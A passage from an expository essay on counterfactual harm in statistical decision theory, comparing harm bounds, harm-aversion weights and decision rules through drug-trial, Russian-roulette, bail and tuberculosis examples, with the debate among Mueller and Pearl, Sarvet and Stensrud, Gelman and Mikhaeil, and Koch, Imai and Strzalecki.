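Many people would not call this harm. By the same definition, switching between two identical pills has an H of 0.25 if every patient has a 50% chance of recovering on either. Watson and Beckers recognise that almost no treatment has an H of zero in their models, so a λ chosen with fixed types of patient in mind is stricter than intended. They suggest setting λ by comparison with the H of a treatment that does nothing. Lowering λ would only strengthen the case for treating here.

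Stochastic monotonicity also helps an agent that has no survey. Under this assumption, treatment is justified whenever τ exceeds λ/(λ + 4). At λ = 2 this threshold is one third, compared with one half without the assumption. The trial's τ of 0.28 is just below one third.

### The price of an assumption

Data can refute stochastic monotonicity but can't confirm it. The test is whether the survival rate under people's own choices lies between p0 and p1, and here it does, since 0.42 is between 0.21 and 0.49. The rate lies in that range exactly when the drug doesn't lower the survival rate of either choosers or avoiders. Tian and Pearl derived the same inequality as a test of classical monotonicity, so the test can't distinguish the two assumptions. As *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out about monotonicity in trials, data that pass such a test usually give no further help in deciding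 whether the assumption holds.

The men in Mueller and Pearl's example fail the test, because 70% survive when they choose their own treatment and only 49% would if all were treated. A failure can mean that the drug harms some people or, as Tian and Pearl note, that the trial and the survey sampled different populations.

If stochastic monotonicity is false, the drug in Watson and Beckers's example might kill 16 patients in every 100 and save 44, with the same trial and survey results. At λ = 2, the net value of treatment would then be 0.44 − 3 × 0.16 = −0.04, so an agent that assumed stochastic monotonicity would treat everyone when it should treat nobody. The loss is fairly small because the survey limits H to 0.16 whether or not the assumption is true. An agent that had only the trial and assumed monotonicity could lose up to 0.14 per patient.

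Using this assumption to reassure a cautious agent is also somewhat circular. The agent worries that the drug might be poisonous to some patients, and stochastic monotonicity assumes that it is poisonous to none. A pharmacologist might have good reasons to believe that, but then the reassurance rests mostly on the pharmacological evidence, and the agent should ask how strong that evidence is. The ε-limited harm assumption is more openly circular. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes it as a relaxation of monotonicity under which at most a share ε of people are harmed. It settles the decision in favour of treatment only if ε is below τ/λ, but the agent wanted to find out whether the share harmed is that low.

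Watson and Beckers's experiments show that a false assumption can pass a test of whether it fits the data. They built a model from census data on education and income, so they knew the true values, and then assumed that everyone's outcome was at least some margin away from certainty. Setting the margin to its true value of about 0.12 narrowed the interval for B from a width of 0.161 to 0.030. The interval for H narrows by the same amount, since B and H differ only by τ. But the data were compatible with margins up to about 0.16, so an analyst who assumed 0.15 would have passed the test and might have reported an interval that excluded the true value.

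One could instead assume that patients who would survive untreated are at least as likely as other patients to survive on the drug. This is plausible if good general health improves survival with or without the drug, but not if the drug is especially dangerous to people who would otherwise survive. Under this assumption, H is at most p0(1 − p1), or 0.107 in the trial, so the agent treats at λ = 2.

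Assumptions of this kind may narrow the interval less on real data. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a trial of a stroke treatment with graded outcomes. Without assumptions, the share of patients harmed could be anything up to 62%. An untestable assumption of positive dependence lowers the limit only to 49%.

### Asking patients what they would choose

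The calculation for choosers and avoiders also shows why Mueller and Pearl's survey gives H exactly for men. None of the men who choose the drug would survive without it, so it can't harm them. Of the men who avoid it, 70% survive, and all of these would have died with it. Avoiders make up 30% of the men, so H is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that this pattern is general. If the data determine H exactly and H is above zero, then within each group (choosers and avoiders) the drug either harms nobody or benefits nobody. They describe the men in the example as "exceptionally adept" at avoiding certain death.

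A doctor who has such data should therefore ask each patient what he would choose and treat only those who would choose the drug. In the example, 70% of men then survive, compared with 49% if all are treated, and the drug harms no one. The value of λ does not affect the doctor's decision, and the exact figure of 0.21 would matter only to someone who had to make the same decision for all men.

Asking is also useful when H remains an interval. In Watson and Beckers's example, the drug raises choosers' survival by 0.30 and harms at most 0.10 of them, so an agent with λ = 2 can treat them without assuming monotonicity. The avoiders gain 0.23 on average, so their break-even point is 0.117. Even under stochastic monotonicity, up to 0.183 of them may be harmed, so whether to treat them remains undecided. The verdict "treat" in the table above is correct if the only alternative is to treat nobody,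 but the large margin for choosers hides the doubt about the avoiders.

### Other ways to divide patients

Any characteristic recorded before treatment can be used in the same way. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the 0.49/0.21 trial into two equal groups. In one, 90% survive with the drug and 40% without it; in the other, 8% survive with it and 2% without it. The probability of harm is at most 0.10 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, so U for the whole population falls from 0.21 to 0.06. An agent with λ = 2 can now treat both groups without assuming anything about how the drug works. Dawid and Senn observe that such data can narrow the bounds even for a new patient whose own test result is unknown.

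Dividing a population into groups does not always narrow the harm interval. The interval's width for any group is the smallest of p1, 1 − p1, p0 and 1 − p0, so it is narrow only where some outcome is nearly certain. Dividing Mueller and Pearl's trial by sex barely narrows the interval because men and women have nearly the same survival rates.

Data on what happens between treatment and outcome can also narrow the interval. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) derives harm bounds for treatments that affect a patient only through an intermediate state, after which everyone in the same state receives the same care. If both options would lead a patient to the same state, her outcome is the same either way, so neither can harm her.

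For example, suppose that after a week 98% of treated patients are stable, compared with 42% of untreated patients. Half of stable patients survive and no others do. The overall survival rates are again 49% and 21%, but the drug can harm only someone who would be stable without it and unstable with it. At most 2% of patients fit that description, and half of them would have survived, so H is at most 0.01. But randomising the drug doesn't randomise the intermediate state, so something unmeasured might affect both a patient's state and her survival. The observed survival rate of stable patients would then be misleading.

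Combining several trials may even determine H exactly. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients and 44% of treated patients survive in one hospital, and 50% and 60% in another. If the drug kills the same fraction of patients who would survive untreated in both hospitals, and saves the same fraction of those who would die untreated, it must kill 20% of the first group and save 40% of the second. H is then 0.02 in the first hospital and 0.10 in the second. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) develops methods for identifying the joint distribution from several experiments, and *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) does so from one study, given two assumptions about a characteristic that the analyst selects. These exact answers still depend on assumptions about how patients would fare both with and without treatment, and nobody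 can observe both outcomes in the same patient.

### Harm along separate causal paths

A treatment can help a patient in one way and harm her in another. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, derive separate bounds on the harm through each path. For a cancer drug that attacks the tumour but is also toxic, *direct harm* is the share of patients who would do worse on the drug even if their toxicity stayed at the level it would have been without the drug. *Indirect harm* is the share who would do worse because of the change in toxicity, given that they take the drug.

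These shares don't add up to total harm. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the direct path harms half of the population and the indirect path exactly cancels that harm, while the reverse happens for the other half. Direct and indirect harm are both 0.5, but total harm is zero because nobody ends up worse off. An agent deciding whether to treat should use total harm. Path-specific harm matters when someone proposes to change the treatment. In this example, blocking the indirect path would remove the benefit that protects the first half and raise total harm to 0.5.

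Yan and colleagues apply the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. On average, moving improved adults' mental health. The researchers estimate that the offer worsened psychological distress for between 34% and 48% of adults. For direct harm, meaning harm not caused by a change in neighbourhood poverty, the bounds are 32% and 46%. For indirect harm they are 4% and 94%, an interval so wide that it is almost uninformative.

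A harm-averse agent shouldn't put these percentages directly into N(H), because they include any worsening on the distress scale, however slight, while N(H) treats every harm as equally bad. The separate estimates for the two paths are also valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both neighbourhood poverty and distress. In simulations with 5,000 people, intervals from a simpler estimation method covered the correct bounds on total harm in as few as 7% of runs, while those from the corrected method covered them in every run.

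### When waiting is worth its cost

*The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) states the standard test that data are worth collecting only if their expected value exceeds their cost. Information is valuable only if some possible result would change what the agent does.

An agent with a prior over H can easily calculate the most that any study could be worth. At λ = 2, the drug had an expected net value of 0.07 per patient under the uniform prior over [0, 0.21]. If the agent knew H exactly, it would withhold the drug whenever H was above 0.14, and the expected value would rise to 0.093. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth about 0.023 per future patient. If patients go without the drug during the study, each loses 0.07 in expectation, so waiting can be worthwhile only if at least three times as many patients will benefit from the answer as have to wait for it. A real study gives less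 than perfect knowledge, so the required ratio is higher.

The agent can avoid that loss by giving the drug while the study runs, if the study doesn't need untreated patients. A question about intended treatment, or an analysis of existing records, may cost almost nothing and take a few weeks.

A maximin agent would withhold the drug anyway, so by its own standard it loses nothing by waiting for the study, however much the delay harms untreated patients. If it commits to a complete plan in advance, it may see no point in the study, given the result of Montiel Olea and colleagues on ignoring data. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that more informative experiments are more valuable to an agent that applies the worst-case rule only after seeing the data.

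Before paying for a study, the agent can calculate how each possible result would change the interval. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, give a general method for finding the tightest bounds from any mixture of surveys and experiments, given a diagram of what causes what. An exact calculation can take impractically long, so they also provide an approximation. The study can't settle the question if no result the agent considers possible would move U below τ/λ or L up to it.

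It is sometimes clear without a computer whether narrowing the interval could change the decision. At λ = 1, the 0.49/0.21 trial already justifies treating everyone rather than nobody, and later evidence about H can't reverse that choice because it can only pick out a value inside the interval. At λ = 100, an agent that refuses the drug would need evidence that U is below 0.0028. Researchers could get that evidence only by dividing patients into groups in which nearly everyone's outcome was certain, and medicine can rarely predict survival that well. A study could much more easily show that the drug harms some small group, but that wouldn't change the agent's decision about treating everyone, since it already refuses.

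Studies may also be unable to narrow the interval. If every patient really has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, and the rest is luck, then no blood test or question about preferences will separate those whom the drug would save from those whom it would kill, and the interval will stay at [0, 0.21]. On Beckers's account H would be 0.107, low enough to treat at λ = 2, but the agent could reach that figure only by assuming that nothing else distinguishes the patients. If it won't assume this, it gains nothing by waiting and has to decide with the interval it has.

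## Whether an agent should care about counterfactual harm at all

If no study can narrow the harm interval further, the agent can pick one of the rules for acting on it, but some statisticians think it should change its goal instead. In their view, a decision shouldn't depend on a quantity that no experiment can measure, and being left with an interval is a sign that H was the wrong thing to care about.

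### Harm as a lower expected utility

Sarvet and Stensrud contrast counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. Treating a patient is harmful in this sense if patients who share his measured features have a lower expected utility with the treatment than without it. The comparison can use only features for which doctors know the treatment's average effect. If utility is simply survival and nobody has measured any features, treatment is harmful in this sense exactly when p1 is below p0. A trial can establish that because it doesn't require knowing how the same patient would fare both with and without treatment.

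In the 0.49/0.21 trial, giving the drug causes no interventionist harm, so the agent gives it. Switching between the two identical pills causes none either. The agent doesn't need a default or a harm aversion λ, and it doesn't have to choose between maximin, minimax regret and the other rules.

Dawid and Senn use classical decision theory to defend the same policy, and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor has a new patient who resembles the patients in a trial. She can work out from the trial how likely he is to survive with and without treatment, and she picks the option with the better prospect. She never needs to know both outcomes for the same person.

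An agent that cares about H has to choose a decision rule for dealing with it. At λ = 2, a maximin agent withholds the drug and a minimax-regret agent gives it, so at least 28 lives in every 100 depend on the choice, and no data could show that the agent chose the wrong rule. Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that minimax regret departs from classical decision theory. An interventionist relies on subjective judgements too, about how bad each outcome is, but needs no further judgement to deal with H.

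Dawid also doubts that the four types of patient exist, and has suggested that they are assumed because the assumption is convenient. If no feature of a patient before treatment corresponds to being "helped" or "harmed", nobody can find out which type the patient is. This objection is weaker when the types have a physical basis, such as a gene that makes a drug toxic, than when survival is partly luck.

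Sarvet and Stensrud add an argument from medical ethics. They draw on the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that a doctor who exposes a patient to risk does wrong if she departs from the standard of due care. Trials often set that standard, but they measure only p1 and p0. A new treatment can therefore become accepted care because it has the same survival rate as the old one, even if it kills some patients whom the old one would have saved. A doctor who prescribes it has met the standard, so her duty not to harm can't simply be a duty to avoid counterfactual harm.

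This shows that medical practice allows counterfactual harm that nobody can detect, though it might not allow the same harm if it were detectable. If researchers found that the new treatment saved one patient in five and killed another one in five, many doctors would stop regarding it as equivalent to the old one.

Sarvet and Stensrud's other objection is harder to answer. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. At λ = 2, the agent values saving a life by withholding three times as highly as saving one by treating. That makes sense only if giving the drug counts as doing something and withholding it doesn't. When a doctor chooses between two active drugs, there is no basis for counting one choice as doing something and the other as not.

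### Mueller and Pearl's reply

Mueller and Pearl answered that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". Their evidence is their survey of men and women, which shows that the drug kills 21 men in every 100 and no women. An agent looking only at the trial would miss this. They also compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians need even for calculating real quantities.

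In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud object that this comparison lets only the counterfactual side use the survey. An interventionist can also use it to calculate the average effect separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would avoid it. The drug lowers survival among men who would avoid it, so giving it to them is harmful in the interventionist sense as well.

They prove that the two approaches always agree about whether the data reveal any harm. This is because the lower bound L within each group is the amount by which treatment lowers the survival rate, or zero if it doesn't lower it. L for the whole population is the average of these amounts, weighted by group size, so it can be above zero only if treatment lowers the survival rate of some group, which is interventionist harm.

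However, the result applies only to harm that can be proved from the data, and most harm-averse agents also respond to harm that is merely consistent with them. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, neither approach detects harm, yet a maximin agent with λ = 2 withholds the drug and an interventionist gives it. Sarvet and Stensrud claim that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings", which evidently do not include this trial.

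The main question is why anyone should care about harm that leaves the average outcome unchanged. In Mueller and Pearl's trial where 10% of patients die in each arm, a patient who knows nothing special about himself has a 90% chance of survival with or without the drug. This is true whether the drug affects nobody or saves some patients and kills others. If he should care which of these the drug does, the reason must be something other than his chance of survival, such as who would be responsible for his death.

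A policy maker may have a better reason to care about counterfactual harm. If the drug kills some people who would have lived and saves others who would have died, the people it kills have a complaint even if the total number of survivors is the same. But this reason applies only if there are particular people whom the drug makes worse off.

### Two revolvers

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case in which no particular person loses. A player has to fire at himself with a revolver that has six chambers and one bullet, but he may switch to a revolver with seven chambers and one bullet. Switching lowers his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so he should obviously switch.

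A harm-averse player may disagree, because the seven-chamber gun might kill him when the six-chamber gun would not have. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, the probabilities of the four types are as follows.

| Type | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 | 30/42 |
| Saved by switching | 1/6 × 6/7 | 6/42 |
| Killed by switching | 5/6 × 1/7 | 5/42 |
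| Dies with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 | 1/42 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil give a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved by switching, which corresponds to λ = 1. Switching then has a net value of 6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42, so the player keeps the more dangerous gun. He keeps it at any λ above 0.2.

The figure of 5/42 depends on assuming independence. Given only the survival rates, 5/6 and 6/7, H could be anywhere in [0, 6/42]. Suppose that a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and that the six-chamber gun fires if the number is below 1/6. If the seven-chamber gun fires when the number is below 1/7, it kills only players whom the other gun would also have killed. H is then zero, and the player switches at any λ. If the seven-chamber gun instead fires when the number is above 6/7, it kills only players who would otherwise have lived. H is then 6/42, and the player switches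 only if λ is below 1/6.

Dropping the assumption therefore doesn't make harm aversion defensible. The player's risk after switching is 1/7 under both arrangements, and it is hard to see why he should care how the computer uses its random number. The problem remains if he knows only the interval. At λ = 1, both maximin and minimax regret without splitting require him to keep the six-chamber gun, because τ (1/42) is less than both λU (6/42) and λ times the midpoint (3/42).

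Gelman and Mikhaeil allow that harm aversion may sometimes be reasonable. They compare the guns with two antidotes for a deadly snakebite. The current antidote fails for the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. Doctors must give everyone the same antidote. The probabilities of death are the same as with the guns, but here switching kills particular people who were safe with the old antidote, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate.

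Another of their examples falls between the guns and the antidotes. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, and it can choose to lose those with numbers divisible by seven instead. The customers it would lose under each option are fixed in advance, as with the antidotes, but nothing relevant distinguishes them. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat this case like the guns. In their view, whether harm aversion is appropriate depends on the motive behind it as well as on the probabilities.

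### The same numbers in court and in the clinic

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply that a preference can be absurd in Russian roulette and reasonable elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to a judge's choice between releasing an arrestee and setting cash bail, which may keep him in jail until his trial. With release, 5/6 of arrestees would avoid another arrest, and with bail 6/7 would. If an arrestee's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 6/42 of arrestees and causes one for 5/42. A judge may care more about harm from state coercion than about the crimes that coercion prevents, and so prefer release.

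The judge's preference is plausible, but it may have nothing to do with counterfactual harm. Bail burdens people whether or not it changes their behaviour. A judge who looks only at what actually happens will also prefer release if she thinks that imposing bail on one person is at least 1/42 as bad as an arrest. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki themselves note that an ordinary utility function can rank the option with worse outcomes higher if the alternative is burdensome enough.

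An earlier version of their reply described a doctor who prefers standard care because of the duty to do no harm. Mikhaeil (2026) answered that version in May, in *The Application Matters*. He concedes that intuitions about roulette may not carry over to medicine, and asks whether medical ethics contains the preference that statisticians attribute to it.

"First, do no harm" does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath. Mikhaeil cites a history by Cedric Smith that traces the phrase to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly all treatment, since only useless remedies are sure to be harmless. The closest Hippocratic instruction to physicians is "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil reads as part of a professional ethic that commits the doctor to her patient and to the limits of her craft, but doesn't assign weights to lives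 saved and lives lost. The patient has to take part in weighing benefits against risks, according to his own values. Mikhaeil suggests that statisticians should estimate those benefits and risks, and work on unequal access to care, rather than try to optimise the decision.

His argument undermines appeals to Hippocrates in support of a positive λ, but it doesn't show that λ should be zero. Some patients will be harm-averse, and if their values count, their doctors will still need to know something about H. The history of a medical motto also has little bearing on what judges or regulators should do.

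### A cycle among three treatments

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two options. They imagine three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
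| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent disease (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant disease (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

If utility is the outcome's place in the ranking, the three options have the same expected utility, and an interventionist is indifferent between them. Trials can't show how the outcomes pair up, but they do limit the probability that a patient would do better on one option than on another:

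- Strong antibiotics beat no treatment with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3.
- Weak antibiotics beat strong antibiotics with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3.
- No treatment beats weak antibiotics with a probability between 2/3 and 5/6.

For example, strong antibiotics cure half of patients, who are better off for it whatever would have happened without treatment. The other half are better off only if they would have died untreated, which is true of at most another 1/6 of patients.

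Suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever the switch is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm him. It moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. Unless the outcomes pair up in an extreme way, the hospital would even pay a small fee for each switch and end up where it started with less money.

The cycle arises because the hospital counts how many patients do better or worse and ignores by how much. With only two possible outcomes, the cycle can't occur, because the share helped minus the share harmed equals the difference between the survival rates.

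It also can't trap an agent that subtracts λ times the size of the harm from the expected gain, as Richens and colleagues do, if the agent's default is its current treatment. Such an agent switches only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so every switch raises expected utility and no series of switches can lead back to the starting point. In the tuberculosis example, the agent stays with its current treatment. If it moved from no treatment to strong antibiotics, between a third and a half of patients would drop two places in the ranking, so at λ = 1 the move would have a net value between −1 and −2/3.

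Sawant and Stensrud's example is therefore a good reason not to rank treatments by the probability of harm alone. It is a weaker objection to harm aversion in general. However, an agent that avoids the cycle in this way has the same drawback as the hospital that keeps using one of two identical pills, which is an attachment to the status quo.

### Coherence over a larger set of outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities which depend on counterfactual outcomes violate the axioms of classical decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published these axioms in 1944. They concern an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities:

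- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

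Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply that the critics' objection depends on what counts as an outcome. If the only outcomes are living and dying, the critics are right, since a player who keeps the six-chamber gun prefers a lower chance of living. But an outcome can also include what the agent did and what would have happened otherwise. "Dies, but would have lived with the other gun" is then a different outcome from "dies, and would have died anyway", and the agent may value them differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies unchanged to these fuller outcomes, so an agent that maximises an expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms.

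The tuberculosis cycle disappears in the same way. Taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is now a different prospect from taking them instead of weak antibiotics. The hospital's three preferences compare six different prospects, so they no longer form a chain.

For a hospital that has to pick one of the three treatments, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki recommend giving each treatment a single score that takes both alternatives into account, because single scores can't form a cycle. If a treatment's score is the expected number of alternatives it beats, and all outcomes are independent, giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the hospital treats nobody. Without weak antibiotics as an option, strong antibiotics would score 7/12 and giving no treatment 5/12, so the hospital would choose strong antibiotics. As with minimax regret, an option that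 isn't chosen can change the choice between the others.

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky are evidence that people care about what might have been. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so this pattern violates independence if the outcomes are amounts of money. A utility that includes regret over missing a better result can explain the pattern, but that doesn't show that an agent should choose the same way.

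The theorem answers the charge that harm aversion contradicts itself. An agent that knows H, or has a prior over it, can have any λ and still be coherent. But coherence in this sense is very easy to achieve. Even someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can be coherent if "tea instead of coffee" and "tea instead of juice" count as different outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't answer the complaint about the guns, which was that the preference isn't sensible.

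Describing the outcomes more fully also wouldn't recover the fees a hospital paid in going round the cycle. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki accept that preferences between the treatments themselves may be intransitive when an agent chooses between them in pairs. They report a condition that rules out this intransitivity, however the outcomes pair up, for an agent that treats no option as the default. The agent's utility must consist of one part that depends only on what actually happens and another that is the same whichever option it picks. Such an agent ignores how outcomes pair up, so it doesn't need H.

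The theorem does not help with the interval either. It ranks policies together with a given distribution of the four types, so an agent that knows only that H is between 0 and 0.21 has to add a rule such as maximin. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki acknowledge that working with bounds can be overcautious or fail to produce a recommendation. They leave the choice of utility to the decision maker, as a matter of ethics and law rather than statistics.

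### Losses that a trial can measure

An agent might keep some concern for what would have happened and give up only the part that data can't measure. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) prove that trial data determine how an agent should rank policies, whatever the population, if and only if its loss (its utility with the sign reversed) is additive. A loss is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and one potential outcome, plus possibly a term that is the same for every decision.

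Additivity is sufficient because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each term depends on the distribution of only one potential outcome, and each arm of a trial provides one such distribution.

The swap that produces the harm interval shows why additivity is also necessary. Replacing a patient who is fine either way and one who is badly off either way with one who is helped and one who is harmed leaves the trial results unchanged. If those results are to determine the agent's choice, the total gain from treating the two patients can't change either:

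gain(helped) + gain(harmed) = gain(fine either way) + gain(badly off either way)

For a harm-averse agent, these gains are 1, −(1 + λ), 0 and 0. The left side is −λ and the right side is 0, so the condition fails unless λ is zero. No analysis of a trial can measure this kind of harm aversion without further assumptions. If the drug harms nobody, every loss becomes additive when there are only two outcomes, but then H is zero and harm aversion has no effect.

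With only two actions, an additive loss leads to the same choices as some ordinary loss that ignores counterfactuals. The agent's choice depends on the difference between the loss from treating and the loss from not treating. Additivity means that this difference is a function of Y(1) minus a function of Y(0). The agent could therefore use the first function as its loss from treating and the second as its loss from not treating. Each depends only on the outcome that actually occurs, and the difference is the same.

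For example, suppose a doctor incurs a loss of 1 if she withholds the drug and the patient dies, and a loss of κ if she gives it to a patient who would have lived without it. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, the expected loss is 0.79 for withholding the drug and 0.21κ for giving it, so she gives it if κ is below about 3.76. She would make the same choice if she ignored counterfactuals and instead assigned a loss of 1 to each untreated patient who dies and a gain of κ to each untreated patient who lives. The original loss also penalizes unnecessary treatment rather than harm, since the doctor loses κ whether the drug kills the patient or he lives either way.

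With three or more actions, additive losses can rank actions in ways that no ordinary loss can. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, supervise him or detain him, where detention prevents any crime. Suppose that the loss is 1 for a crime, 0.2 for detention, and a further 0.5 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. Suppose also that half of arrestees would commit a crime if released, so the expected loss from release is 0.5. If 50% of arrestees would commit no crime under supervision, the expected loss from detention is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and detention is better than release. If 90% would commit no crime under supervision, the expected loss from detention is 0.65, and release is better. An ordinary loss would rank release and detention the same way in both cases, because the results of those two actions are the same.

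The judge can therefore account for needless severity towards the arrestee, because that depends on one potential outcome at a time. She might also want to treat releasing someone as especially bad if supervision would have prevented his crime. But that depends on his outcomes under both release and supervision, so including it would make the loss non-additive. She has to leave out this second consideration, which is the one that resembles counterfactual harm.

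### Harm as a lowered chance

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose keeping the asymmetry between harm and benefit but applying it to people's chances instead of their outcomes. Every player has a 5/6 chance of surviving with the six-chamber gun and a 6/7 chance with the seven-chamber gun. Switching harms nobody because it raises everyone's chance by 1/42, so the player switches.

Potential outcomes that are themselves random are called stochastic. Watson and Beckers use them to tighten the bounds on H. Gelman and Mikhaeil instead propose a definition of harm based on them, in which a treatment harms someone only if it lowers that person's chance of a good outcome. Under this definition, switching between the two identical pills harms nobody, even if recovery is partly luck. With each snakebite antidote, a person is certain either to live or to die, so switching antidotes still harms 5/42 of people.

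Koch, Imai and Strzalecki object that the proposal doesn't determine a unique utility. The original utility gives a value of 0.5 to saving a person and −1 to killing him, and many formulas agree with it when each chance is 0 or 1 but differ for chances in between. Here are three, with p0 and p1 as the chances of survival before and after the switch:

| Formula | Value of switching guns | Choice |
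|---|---|---|
| 0.5 if p1 is higher than p0, −1 if it is lower | 0.5 | switch |
| 0.5(1 − p0)p1 − p0(1 − p1) | −1/21 | keep |
| Half of any rise in the chance, or minus the whole of any fall | 1/84 | switch |

Gelman and Mikhaeil use the formula in the last row. The formula in the middle row multiplies the chances, which amounts to assuming that the outcomes are independent. It therefore leads to the recommendation they wanted to avoid. The objection shows that someone has to choose a formula, but anyone who accepts their argument about the guns already has a reason to reject the middle one.

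Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also show that the proposal can violate the independence axiom. In their example, an agent is indifferent between a treatment that kills everyone and one that kills 60% of people and saves the other 40%. This happens because their formula depends only on whether the average chance rises or falls. Under the formula that Gelman and Mikhaeil use, the treatments have values of −1 and −0.2, so the agent prefers the second and the counterexample fails.

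The asymmetry doesn't affect the agent's choice when everyone has the same chances. A treatment then either raises every patient's chance of survival or lowers it, and the agent picks the option with the higher survival rate, just as an interventionist would. Harm aversion matters only when a treatment raises some people's chances and lowers other people's, and the agent has to make the same decision for all of them. Gelman and Mikhaeil discuss such a case, in which a new headache treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well for other people.

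In these cases, harm is again known only as an interval. If all patients in the 0.49/0.21 trial have the same chances, the drug lowers nobody's chance of survival. But it is possible that 21% of patients were certain to live without the drug and certain to die with it. The average drop in the chance of survival, taken over all patients and counting those whose chances don't fall as zero, can be anything from 0 to 0.21. This is the same interval as for H, because a patient whose outcome is certain is one whose chance is 0 or 1.

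Knowledge of how the drug works is more useful under this definition. If pharmacologists establish that the drug lowers nobody's chance of survival, it causes no harm in the new sense, and the agent can give it at any λ. Under the same assumption, H could still be as high as 0.115 given Watson and Beckers's data.

It is less clear what a patient's chance is. If it depends only on what doctors can measure, lowering it is the same as interventionist harm. If it depends on every detail of his body, it may be close to 0 or 1, and lowering it is then almost the same as counterfactual harm. An agent that defines harm as lowering a patient's chance has to decide which differences between patients count. If those include differences that nobody has measured, the agent still needs a rule for acting on an interval.

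## The rules compared on the same cases

The table below applies five rules to four treatments. The harm aversion λ is 2, the cap ε is 0.05, and not treating is the default. The first treatment is the drug from the 0.49/0.21 trial. The second is for a disease that kills 95% of untreated patients, the third slightly improves a recovery rate that is already high, and the fourth does exactly as well as no treatment. Minimax regret here excludes splitting. The uniform prior spreads the agent's belief evenly over the harm interval.

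| Case | p1 | p0 | Harm interval | Strict cap | Lenient cap | Maximin | Minimax regret | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49/0.21 trial | 0.49 | 0.21 | [0, 0.21] | forbids | permits | withhold | treat | treat |
| Deadly disease | 0.60 | 0.05 | [0, 0.05] | permits | permits | treat | treat | treat |
| Small gain | 0.93 | 0.90 | [0, 0.07] | forbids | permits | withhold | withhold | withhold |
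| Equal options | 0.50 | 0.50 | [0, 0.50] | forbids | permits | withhold | withhold | withhold |

The last two columns match because both rules judge H at the midpoint of its interval.

All five rules favour treating the deadly disease, since the drug can harm only the 5% who would survive anyway. The strict cap only just permits treatment, and would forbid it if 6% survived untreated, even though the drug would then raise survival by 54 percentage points.

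In the 0.49/0.21 trial, the strict cap and maximin both reject the drug, but only maximin takes its benefit into account. If the drug raised survival to 65%, maximin would favour it and the cap would still forbid it. The cap can also permit a treatment that maximin rejects, such as one that raises recovery from 95% to 96%. H is then at most 0.04, which the cap allows, but maximin rejects the treatment because the gain of 0.01 is smaller than the possible weighted harm of 0.08.

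Only the lenient cap permits the treatment with a small gain. Even minimax regret rules it out, because the treatment is worthwhile only if it harms fewer than 15 people in 1,000, and the trial results are consistent with up to 70. Any justification for giving it must therefore come from knowledge of how it works. The choice between equal options is the same as the choice between the two identical pills, and again only the lenient cap permits a switch.

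These verdicts depend on λ more in some cases than in others. The next table gives the largest λ at which an agent still treats.

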